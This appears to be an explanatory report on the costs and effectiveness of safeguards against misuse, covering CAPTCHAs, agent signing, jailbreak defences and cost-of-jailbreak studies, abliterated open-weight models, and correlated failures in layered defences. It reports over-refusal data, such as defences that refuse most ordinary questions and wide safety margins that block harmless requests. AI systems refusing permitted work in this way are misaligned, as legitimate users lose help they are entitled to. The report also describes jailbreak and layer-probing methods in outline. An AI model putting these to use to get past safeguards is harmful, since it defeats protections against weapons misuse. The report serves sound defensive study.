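Device attestation replaces the puzzle with evidence that the visitor is using a genuine phone or computer. Apple introduced a version called Private Access Tokens in 2022. When a website asks for a token, Apple checks the device and its account, and a separate company then signs the token. The website learns that the device is genuine, but not which device it is. The visitor doesn't have to do anything, so this is much easier than a puzzle for many disabled people.

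Attackers can buy genuine phones too, so how much attestation costs them depends mostly on how many tokens each device can get. Suppose a phone costs $100 and lasts a year. If it can get 100 tokens a day, each thousand tokens costs the attacker about $2.70, not much more than solving puzzles. With a limit of ten a day, the cost rises to about $27, which would make selling email accounts at $8 per thousand unprofitable. But a limit that low could inconvenience some honest people, such as a family sharing one tablet.

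Attestation also gives device makers some control over who can use the web. People with old phones, modified software or less common operating systems may have no company to vouch for them, just as Linux users can't play games whose anti-cheat software doesn't support their system. In 2023 Google proposed letting websites check the software a visitor was using. Critics objected that websites could use this to shut out unapproved browsers, and Google dropped the proposal that November. A website can avoid excluding people by offering another way in to visitors without a token, but attackers will then use that instead.

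### When the program is a customer

CAPTCHAs are designed to block programs on the assumption that they are unwelcome. That assumption is becoming less useful as people ask AI agents to book tables, compare prices and fill in forms for them. Zhang and colleagues point out that one failed CAPTCHA can stop an agent's entire task. If a person has authorised the agent and the website would have served that person, blocking the agent is a false positive.

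One answer is for agents to identify themselves. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. Nobody can imitate the agent without stealing the private key. The website can then verify which company sent the request and admit the agents it trusts, limit how much they do, or charge them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025.

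A signature identifies only agents whose makers want them to be identified. Spammers won't sign their agents, so a website still needs a way to handle unsigned visitors. A signed agent can also misbehave if its user tells it to, and the website then depends on the agent's company to find and stop that user. The company can do this only if it keeps records of what its customers' agents do.

Small developers could lose out if websites accept only agents on a list that a few large companies maintain. An independent programmer's harmless tool might face more obstacles than a major company's agent doing the same thing. Requiring every visitor, human or not, to sign would close the gap that spammers use, but it would also end anonymous browsing.

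## What do jailbreak defences achieve if AI models can still be jailbroken?

A company that hosts an AI model can keep checking its users, whereas a website usually tests a visitor once and then lets them in. Experts can still jailbreak the best-defended models, but this repeated checking has increased the time they need from a few minutes to many hours, at least for requests about biological weapons.

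### The main defences

In refusal training, the developer gives the model many harmful requests before release and rewards it for declining them, until it also declines harmful requests that were not in its training data. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But training only makes refusals likely, so some prompts still get harmful answers.

Classifiers run alongside the model. One may check a request before the model answers, and another may check the answer as it appears and cut it off partway. A prompt that gets past the model's own refusals may still set off a classifier, and the developer can update a classifier without retraining the model.

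Monitoring after the fact means searching records of past conversations, which can reveal someone who has sent 50 slightly suspicious requests over a month. By then it's too late to withhold the answers, but the developer can ban the account, so the attacker needs a new one and perhaps a new phone number or payment card.

Developers also patch jailbreaks they learn about, so fewer people share the cost of finding each one. Suppose an expert's time costs $100 an hour and a new jailbreak takes seven hours to find, for a total of $700. If it works for a year and 1,000 people use it, the cost is 70 cents each. If the developer fixes it after two days, when only five people have used it, the cost is $140 each.

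A known jailbreak can keep working on new models if the developer doesn't patch it. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Testing each defence separately can reveal a weakness that testing them together would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests when its classifiers were off. With the full safeguards on, it always refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all even without classifiers. Without that fix, anyone who got past the classifiers would have reached a model that rarely refused these requests.

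### How one company's classifiers improved

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the classifiers by paying people to attack them. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

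| Version | Attackers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Running cost, compared with the older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Checks each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

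The older version checked requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. Checking each answer together with its request made such attacks harder but raised the cost of running the system by 50%. The researchers then cut the cost by screening all traffic with a small classifier and sending only about 10% of it to a larger one.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the model as it writes. The model already produces those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both to decide whether to stop the answer.

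The drop in serious weaknesses, from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand queries, is less certain than it looks because the final figure is based on a single weakness. Even if the final version were no better than the older one, testers would have about a 15% chance of finding so few. Other results also suggest an improvement. Four attacks on the older version got all eight questions answered in enough detail to count, while no attack on the final version did so in about 1,700 hours of testing.

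Cunningham and colleagues also report that refusals on real traffic fell from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%, or from about one in 260 to one in 2,000. The higher figure comes from Anthropic's original 2025 system. The older version that they rebuilt for this comparison refused only 0.073% of requests, and compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third.

Paid testers found no jailbreak that got the version with the low-compute first check to answer all eight questions. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paid testers' results are therefore a better guide to what a skilled, persistent person can do than to what the best attackers can do.

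Zhu and colleagues found a similar divide when they later tried their 28 jailbreaks on three Claude models with classifiers, using 25 harmful biology requests. The classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks almost every time, including many from experienced testers. The strongest jailbreak nearly always got through, as described earlier, and a few others often did.

### What a bypass does to the answers

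Cunningham and colleagues also measured the jailbreak tax, the loss of quality that a bypass can cause, for two bypasses that had worked against the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one bypass and to 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four options.

However, an attacker can look for a jailbreak that lowers the quality of answers less, and the difference between those two scores suggests that such jailbreaks exist. AISI found that its experts' jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting did better on every test with an average jailbreak than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one. So even an attacker who loses some quality may do better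 by jailbreaking a new model than by using an older one without restrictions.

### Why some models take 40 times longer to break

AISI's experts broke one system in ten minutes and another, from six months later, in more than seven hours, which is about 40 times the effort. This comparison covers only one attack on each system, and both attacks were aimed at biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger in those six months.

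Models are often much easier to jailbreak in other areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies describes a model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers often build extra classifiers for only one kind of harm. They can also block more requests in areas with few legitimate uses, because doing so inconveniences fewer people. AISI also found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

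AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted jailbreaks, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort each company put into building and testing its defences. Developers therefore can't expect their models to become harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable.

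### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI measured these differences in tests in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester then put together another 500.

The researchers tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more, and then on a full set of 72 if it passed again. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any area.

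| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost of a universal jailbreak is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

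A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to stop at the first success. That cost is roughly

price per query × attacks tried × queries per attack

Suppose a query costs 10 cents and one attack in 100 is universal. Trying 100 attacks on eight requests each costs $80. Testing the promising one on about 100 more requests to confirm it is reliable brings the total to about $90. The researchers' fuller calculation, which also allows for near-identical attacks, gave $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology, where random attacks found nothing.

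These estimates depend heavily on the method. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. For Grok, cyber was the cheapest area by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the fuller calculation. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so it is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the success rate of such attacks is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300 before one works. A bigger test that also found no working attacks would have given a higher figure. The true cost for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be far above $14,000, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind.

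There could also be a cheaper jailbreak that FAR.AI didn't try. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt in response to what the model does. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest they could have run. The strongest jailbreak in the study by Zhu and colleagues was adaptive, and AISI's experts had hours to adjust their approach. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore compatible with AISI having jailbroken every system it tested.

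The costs also exclude obtaining FAR.AI's tools and replacing banned accounts, both of which would make a real attack more expensive. But the expert's attacks succeeded far more often than the random ones, so someone with the same skill might pay less.

FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. FAR.AI used software to classify answers as harmful or not, and when people checked a sample, they found that it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The software can still detect universal biology jailbreaks, since it found ten for an earlier Grok model.

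### What newer tests add

All four companies' models keep changing, and a more recent set of results comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. For two models released in November 2026, the results were:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
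| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's test, Google's model is still easier to break than OpenAI's, but the gap is much smaller than the one FAR.AI found between the companies' earlier models. This doesn't prove that Google has caught up, because FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that work repeatedly, while Gray Swan counts single successes.

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if people can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of jailbreaking GPT-6.2 Astra on biology at least once in 24 attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon in 11. But if each failed attempt carried a 10% risk of an account ban, the attacker would succeed before being banned only about 23% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 40% with Gemini 4 Neon.

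Gray Swan also runs public contests. In the one that ended on 27 November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. About three-quarters of the 4,508 participants never broke any model, but the rest did so more than 150,000 times in total. An ordinary user would probably do worse, because the participants had chosen to enter a jailbreaking contest.

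Success is defined in so many ways that it is hard to tell from a headline how bad a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Under such a system, a jailbreak that gets one crude answer would rank well below one that gets expert help with a whole project.

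A model that refused every request would come first in a ranking based only on resistance to jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also gives models credit for answering harmless requests.

### Where a refused attacker can go

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, argues that if one model refuses an attacker, they will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest models available. For example, an attacker who can't jailbreak Fable 5 can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58.

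Even perfect safeguards prevent very little harm if another developer's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak. They would still prevent harm by people who give up after one refusal.

Strengthening the safeguards on the weakest model can be worth more than its share of users would suggest. Suppose four equally capable models are available and three are well defended. Strengthening the fourth removes the easy alternative for everyone the other three have refused, so the other developers' spending on safeguards starts to produce results.

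Open-weight models limit what safeguards on other models can achieve, because they give attackers alternatives that no developer can withdraw. The more capable the open-weight models are, the more this matters. American and British government testers evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, in a report published by NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Strong safeguards on the American models would therefore deny an attacker only the extra steps those models can complete.

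That advantage is temporary. AISI's report put the gap between the best closed models and open ones at four to eight months. Good safeguards on the leading models can still delay when a new capability becomes cheap and widely available to criminals. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the new models can find. As with copy protection on a new game, a few months' delay may make the safeguards worthwhile, but only if defenders use that time.

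### Should open-weight models refuse anything?

Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Someone who permanently removes a model's refusals can share the altered copy, as crackers do with games. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse in a West Point journal, calls these altered models "abliterated".

People often don't need to alter a model's weights to get around its safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, methods that need little skill broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, gave harmful help in response to only 0.3% of direct requests. A simple bypass raised that to as much as 99.4%, according to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026).

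Kimi's refusal training does almost nothing against someone who knows about the bypass (the 99.4% figure), but it works very well against someone who simply asks (the 0.3% figure). Many people never go further than asking. An angry teenager who asks how to hurt a classmate, for example, may drop the idea after a refusal.

Refusal training also sets the default for products built on the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so most people will use it through a company that hosts it. Many of these companies will leave the refusals in place, and some will add their own classifiers.

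The case against jailbreak defences is that they mostly stop people who would have done the least harm. A terrorist group that wants help with a weapon has a strong reason to look for a model that won't refuse, and needs to find only one. The defences also cause models to refuse harmless requests from honest users, and may lead the developer or the public to believe that a model is safer than it is.

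Refusal training seems worth keeping in open-weight models because it takes few resources and protects against casual misuse. But when deciding whether a model is safe to release, a developer should assume that someone will soon remove the refusals.

When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that attackers could remove the safeguards. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company retrained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high biological risk. This test measures what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards, which is the right thing to measure for a release that nobody can reverse. A more capable model might fail the test, and the developer would then have to hold back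 the weights or make the model less capable.

### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Developers can make an open-weight model less dangerous by filtering harmful material out of its training data. Someone who removes the model's refusals then gets much less harmful information from it, because it wasn't trained on that material.

AISI reported early evidence in 2025 that filtering training data can prevent models from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but said it was unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice. In *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment from the same year, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after training on 300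 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, which is a serious limitation if a model can search the web or read scientific papers. These models were also very small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge on its own.

Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. Specialist facts about a pathogen appear in a fairly small number of documents, and most users never need those facts. But the ability to attack software comes from general programming skill, so a developer can't remove that ability entirely without making the model worse at programming.

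Moonshot nevertheless tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did so amid growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot was unusually frank about how it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights.

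FAR.AI's 99.4% figure doesn't show that this failed, because a model can agree to help with an attack and still be bad at it. A fairer test would be to try to train the ability back in and measure how much time and money that takes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

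## Do several breakable layers add up to strong protection?

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. A hosted AI model may have refusal training, classifiers and account bans, and a bank has passwords, fraud checks and the power to reverse a transfer. Security specialists call this defence in depth. An attacker has to beat more than one safeguard to succeed, so several weak layers can protect a product well, but only if each layer takes a different attack to defeat.

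### Why the misses don't simply multiply

Imagine 10,000 attacks on a product with three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the first lets through 1,000 attacks, the second lets through 100 of those, and the third lets through 10. Together they miss 0.1%, because

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose a fifth of each layer's misses have a common cause that defeats all three layers, such as an out-of-date list of known attacks that they all use.

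1. Each layer misses 1,000 attacks, and the common cause accounts for 200 of them. Those 200 get past everything.
2. Of the other 9,800 attacks, each layer misses 800, or about 8.2%.
3. The layers fail independently on these, so the first lets through 800, the second about 65 and the third about 5.
4. In total about 205 attacks get through. That is about 2%, some twenty times more than before.

Reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor, β. If each layer misses a share p of attacks, at least β × p of all attacks will get through, however many layers the developer adds.

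| Share of each layer's misses with a common cause | Three layers miss | Four layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

With three layers and a beta factor of 20%, adding a fourth layer stops about five more attacks in 10,000, while cutting the beta factor to 5% instead stops almost 150 more.

### Security products that miss the same attacks

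Companies often buy several security products and multiply their miss rates. If two products each miss one attack in 100, this calculation suggests that the pair will miss one in 10,000. Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* reports that NSS Labs, a company that tested such products, found that the method greatly overstates the protection.

*Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) compares test results for 37 security products, in 606 pairs, against exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. Only 3% of the pairs caught every exploit. For 91% of the pairs, multiplying the two products' miss rates underestimated the share of exploits that both missed, by a factor of 6.1 on average.

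In the clearest result, nine firewalls missed an average of 4% of 1,711 exploits, and eight exploits got past all nine. If the firewalls had failed independently, the chance of even one exploit getting past all nine would have been less than one in a billion.

Even so, adding a second network product cut the average share of missed exploits from 5.8% to 0.8%, about a sevenfold reduction. If the products had failed independently, pairs would have missed roughly 0.3%. Pairing helped antivirus products much less, cutting misses from 45.4% to 26%, but NSS Labs tested them on only 43 exploits.

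Frei blames the overlap on vendors getting their threat information from the same sources. That is plausible, but some exploits may also be harder to detect, whatever information a vendor has.

### How unrelated layers can fail together

Two layers can fail together even if they share no code, supplier or data. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain this with a result from research on software reliability. The chance that layers A and B both miss the next attack is

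(A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss.

For example, suppose half of all attacks come from programs and half from people working by hand. Two filters each miss 2% of the automated attacks and 18% of the manual ones, so each misses 10% on average. Together they miss 0.04% of automated attacks (2% of 2%) and 3.24% of manual ones (18% of 18%), which averages 1.64%. Multiplying their average miss rates would give only 1%. The extra 0.64 percentage points are the covariance, which comes entirely from both filters being weaker against the same type of attack.

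If the second filter has the opposite strengths, the pair misses 0.36% of each kind of attack, which is less than if the filters failed independently. A developer choosing a second filter therefore needs to know what each candidate misses, and an average score doesn't show this. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring performance separately for each type of attack.

Littlewood and Strigini also describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs to do the same job. The programs' failures were quite strongly correlated, although a system combining several versions was still much more reliable on average than a single version. They conclude that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct".

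AI safeguards can have the same problem. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that allow or block actions an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a database. Several were AI models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. Yang tried them on 560 actions they should have blocked.

Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear improvement. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

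So the rules and the judges seem to make different mistakes, although the 1.3% is only seven actions. The rules and judges overlapped more on another team's set of actions, where all the safeguards did much worse. Nobody was adapting their attacks to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them.

### What one layer adds

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends" defence in depth, but "nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's marginal value is the extra harm prevented by adding it to the other layers.

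Suppose a filter stops 600 of 1,000 attacks on its own. If the other layers already stop the same 600, adding the filter blocks no more attacks, and 400 still get through. If it stops 60% of the 400 that the other layers miss, it prevents another 240. The filter's success rate on its own is 60% in both cases. A filter that blocks nothing extra may still be worth running if it costs little to run and reduces the load on a more expensive layer.

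A developer can measure what a layer adds to the others by running the same attacks against the full system and against a copy with that layer switched off, then comparing how many succeed. Because layers may inspect different parts of an attack, such as an email, a web page and a downloaded file, Boggs, Du and Stolfo proposed in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* linking all the data from each attack. Testers can then compare very different products on the same attack.

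Yang measured how many dangerous actions an extra layer caught after three AI judges missed them. The last column gives a range because there were four possible panels of three judges.

| Layer added | Missed alone | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth AI judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| The same rules with extra ones for cloud services | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
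| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 to 3 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rule set's misses by 20% but added no protection to the system as a whole, because the judges already caught those actions. A developer who tested the rules alone would have seen a clear improvement.

In these figures, a referral to a human reviewer counts as a miss. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, and its results were far better when each referral counted as a catch. Counting referrals as catches is fair only if the developer has people to review them.

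A developer who tests overlapping layers by switching them off one at a time can also be misled. If two filters stop the same 600 attacks, both appear worthless because switching off either one makes no difference, but switching off both lets all 600 through. After dropping one layer, the developer has to measure the others again.

### When attackers adapt

A test with a fixed set of attacks shows how well a layer stops those attacks, but real attackers change their approach when they fail. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on two small, older AI models. One filter blocked every prompt from a fixed attack and none of the 100 prompts from an adaptive one. Switching that filter off would make a big difference against the fixed attack but none against the adaptive one.

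Whole systems can look stronger than they are for the same reason. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that existing attacks never beat its best layered defence on questions about catastrophic misuse, but an attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time.

In a fairer test, attackers get the same time and budget against both versions of the system and can adapt to each. If hardly any attacks succeed, the developer can instead compare how much effort it takes to break each version. For example, if experts need ten hours to break the full system and eight hours to break it without one layer, that layer adds about two hours of work.

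Fixed tests can also make a layer look less useful than it is. A developer may collect test attacks from its own records, but those records will contain few of the attacks that people stopped trying because the layer blocked them. If the developer drops the layer, people may try those attacks again.

A developer also can't work out the strength of a whole system by testing each layer separately. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of them. When they attacked all six together, 57% got through, compared with 65% for the best safeguard alone.

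Chance probably explains part of that ten-point gap. The attack didn't always succeed on the same requests from run to run, so a request that happened to fail in any of the six separate tests counted as blocked. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests per run, but the reported correlation between runs implies that any two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of them. The prediction was still too optimistic, and the developer would have learned this only by attacking the assembled system.

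A seventh safeguard, a classifier, provided almost all the protection, letting through only 3% of attacks on its own. But a different kind of attacker got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts, so the value of adding even the strongest layer depended on who was attacking.

### What makes layers more independent

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make backup systems less likely to fail together. Designers can keep the systems apart, for instance with separate power supplies, require them to work in different ways, or choose each one to be strong where the others are weak. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky write in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants commonly have several protection systems of different designs, each of which reads the plant's data separately and can shut the reactor down. Identical systems would protect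 against a broken part but not against a design mistake they all share.

Software safeguards often benefit most from layers that examine different signals. For example, a website can combine a puzzle with a limit on how many accounts can use one payment card. A program that solves the puzzle still has to find more cards. Anthropic's newest classifiers also benefited from combining two kinds of signal.

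Having different administrators control different layers helps too, because someone who steals an administrator's password may be able to switch off every layer that administrator controls. But products from different vendors aren't necessarily independent, since they may use the same threat information or depend on the same part of the computer. Dark Reading describes how security researcher Rahul Kashyap got past seven layers on one computer with a single exploit. All seven depended on the kernel, so an attacker who controlled it could defeat them all.

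Layers can also act at different times. A later review of a user's requests uses different information from a check at sign-up, so it may catch someone the first check missed.

### When an extra layer makes things worse

Every layer, such as an anti-cheat kernel driver, adds code that attackers can target. Suppose a new scanner would prevent two of the ten break-ins a company has each year. If the scanner can read everything on the network, a flaw in it might lead to 60 break-ins at once. Even if that happened only once in 20 years, it would add an average of three break-ins a year, more than the two the scanner prevents.

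Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find websites and are meant to back each other up. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times as much effort as breaking into one. But if damage to any one server can corrupt the rest, each extra server gives the attacker another way in. If each server has an independent 1% chance of being broken into, the chance of at least one break-in is about 12%.

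An extra layer can also help attackers by revealing which layer stopped them. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. The attack that succeeded 71% of the time relied on this kind of information. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time, whichever layer caused it. The disadvantage is that honest users can't tell what went wrong either.

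More layers usually mean more false positives as well, because a legitimate request, like an attack, has to get past every layer. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, together they may block almost 3%.

Layers can also interact in ways that separate tests don't reveal. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave one of their models 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Without any safeguards, the model refused 8. When they tested seven safeguards one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. With all seven running together, the system refused 83.

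## What do AI safeguards cost legitimate users, and how have developers adjusted them?

The harmless prompts in that test resembled harmful ones, so most people see far fewer refusals than it found. But as with cheat detection, most people an AI classifier stops are likely to be honest.

### Hundreds of false alarms for each real one

Suppose one exchange in a million is harmful, and a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, the rate Anthropic reported for the final version of its classifier. Out of a million exchanges, it flags 500. Even if it catches the harmful one, the other 499 are false positives.

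That may be a good trade or a terrible one, depending on what a false positive costs and how much harm the classifier prevents. Blocking is worthwhile if

H > 499 × c

where H is the average harm that blocking a harmful exchange prevents, and c is the cost of each false positive. If a wrongly blocked user loses a dollar's worth of time, H has to be more than $499. A classifier that blocks requests for insults would fail this test. One that blocks help with biological weapons could pass it easily. Suppose one in 100,000 of the harmful exchanges would otherwise have led to an attack that did $1 billion of damage. H is then $10,000, about 20 times the cost. But H falls towards zero if another model would give the same answer.

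The consequences of a false positive depend on what the developer does with a flag. Sending the request to a slightly weaker model does the user little harm. Banning every flagged account would remove 499 innocent people for each guilty one, which is hard to justify for almost any harm the ban is meant to prevent. If a person spends two minutes checking each flag, 500 flags take about 17 hours. A company might accept that much work to catch misuse involving weapons, but it wouldn't to catch insults.

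A low average rate of wrongful blocking can also hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 499 of every million exchanges, and all 499 come from biologists, who send only 1,000 of the million. About half of the biologists' exchanges are then wrongly blocked.

### Defences that did worse than nothing

Besides refusing harmless requests, a model with safeguards can lose accuracy and need more computing. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these effects for 11 defences on six small open-weight models, along with how many unsafe requests each model still answered. The table gives some of their results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

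| Defence | Unsafe requests answered | Ordinary questions refused | Maths accuracy | Health accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 1.6% | 81% | 53% |
| Self-Paraphrase (rewords the request first) | 31.5% | 5.1% | 64% | 12% |
| Self-Defend (checks the request for harm first) | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% | 14% |
| PPL (blocks text that looks statistically unusual) | 7.0% | 42.9% | 81% | 53% |
| SmoothLLM (answers several altered copies) | 7.0% | 1.6% | 55% | 51% |

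With Self-Paraphrase, Llama answered four times as many unsafe requests as it did with no defence. The defence made five of the six models less safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewording a request often preserves its harmful intent. It may also remove the wording that would have made the model refuse.

Self-Defend let through the fewest unsafe requests on five of the six models, though its side effects varied widely by model. It did not affect Llama's maths score, but on Mistral, another small model, it cut the maths score from 55% to 1% and refused 68% of ordinary questions. SmoothLLM's repeated answers raised Llama's energy use by more than 400%.

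Zhang and colleagues recommend simple filters like PPL as the default for general-purpose assistants because PPL preserved accuracy well. This advice is odd, since with PPL every model refused more than 40% of ordinary questions, and the number of unsafe answers barely fell.

The unsafe requests in this test were plain ones, with no jailbreak. PPL and SmoothLLM are meant to catch jailbreaks that contain strings of strange text, so the test measured their drawbacks properly but probably understated their benefits. The six models are also much weaker than those leading companies now sell. The results are a poor guide to choosing a defence, but they give developers good reason to test any defence on their own models before relying on it.

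### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

The best-documented case of a company publicly adjusting its safeguards began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had previously offered models this capable only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. That group now received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

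Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic admitted from the start that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a classifier set to block only harmful requests will miss some, so the company also blocks requests that are probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more of the harmful requests, and it means that someone who gets just past the classifier's boundary usually reaches something harmless.

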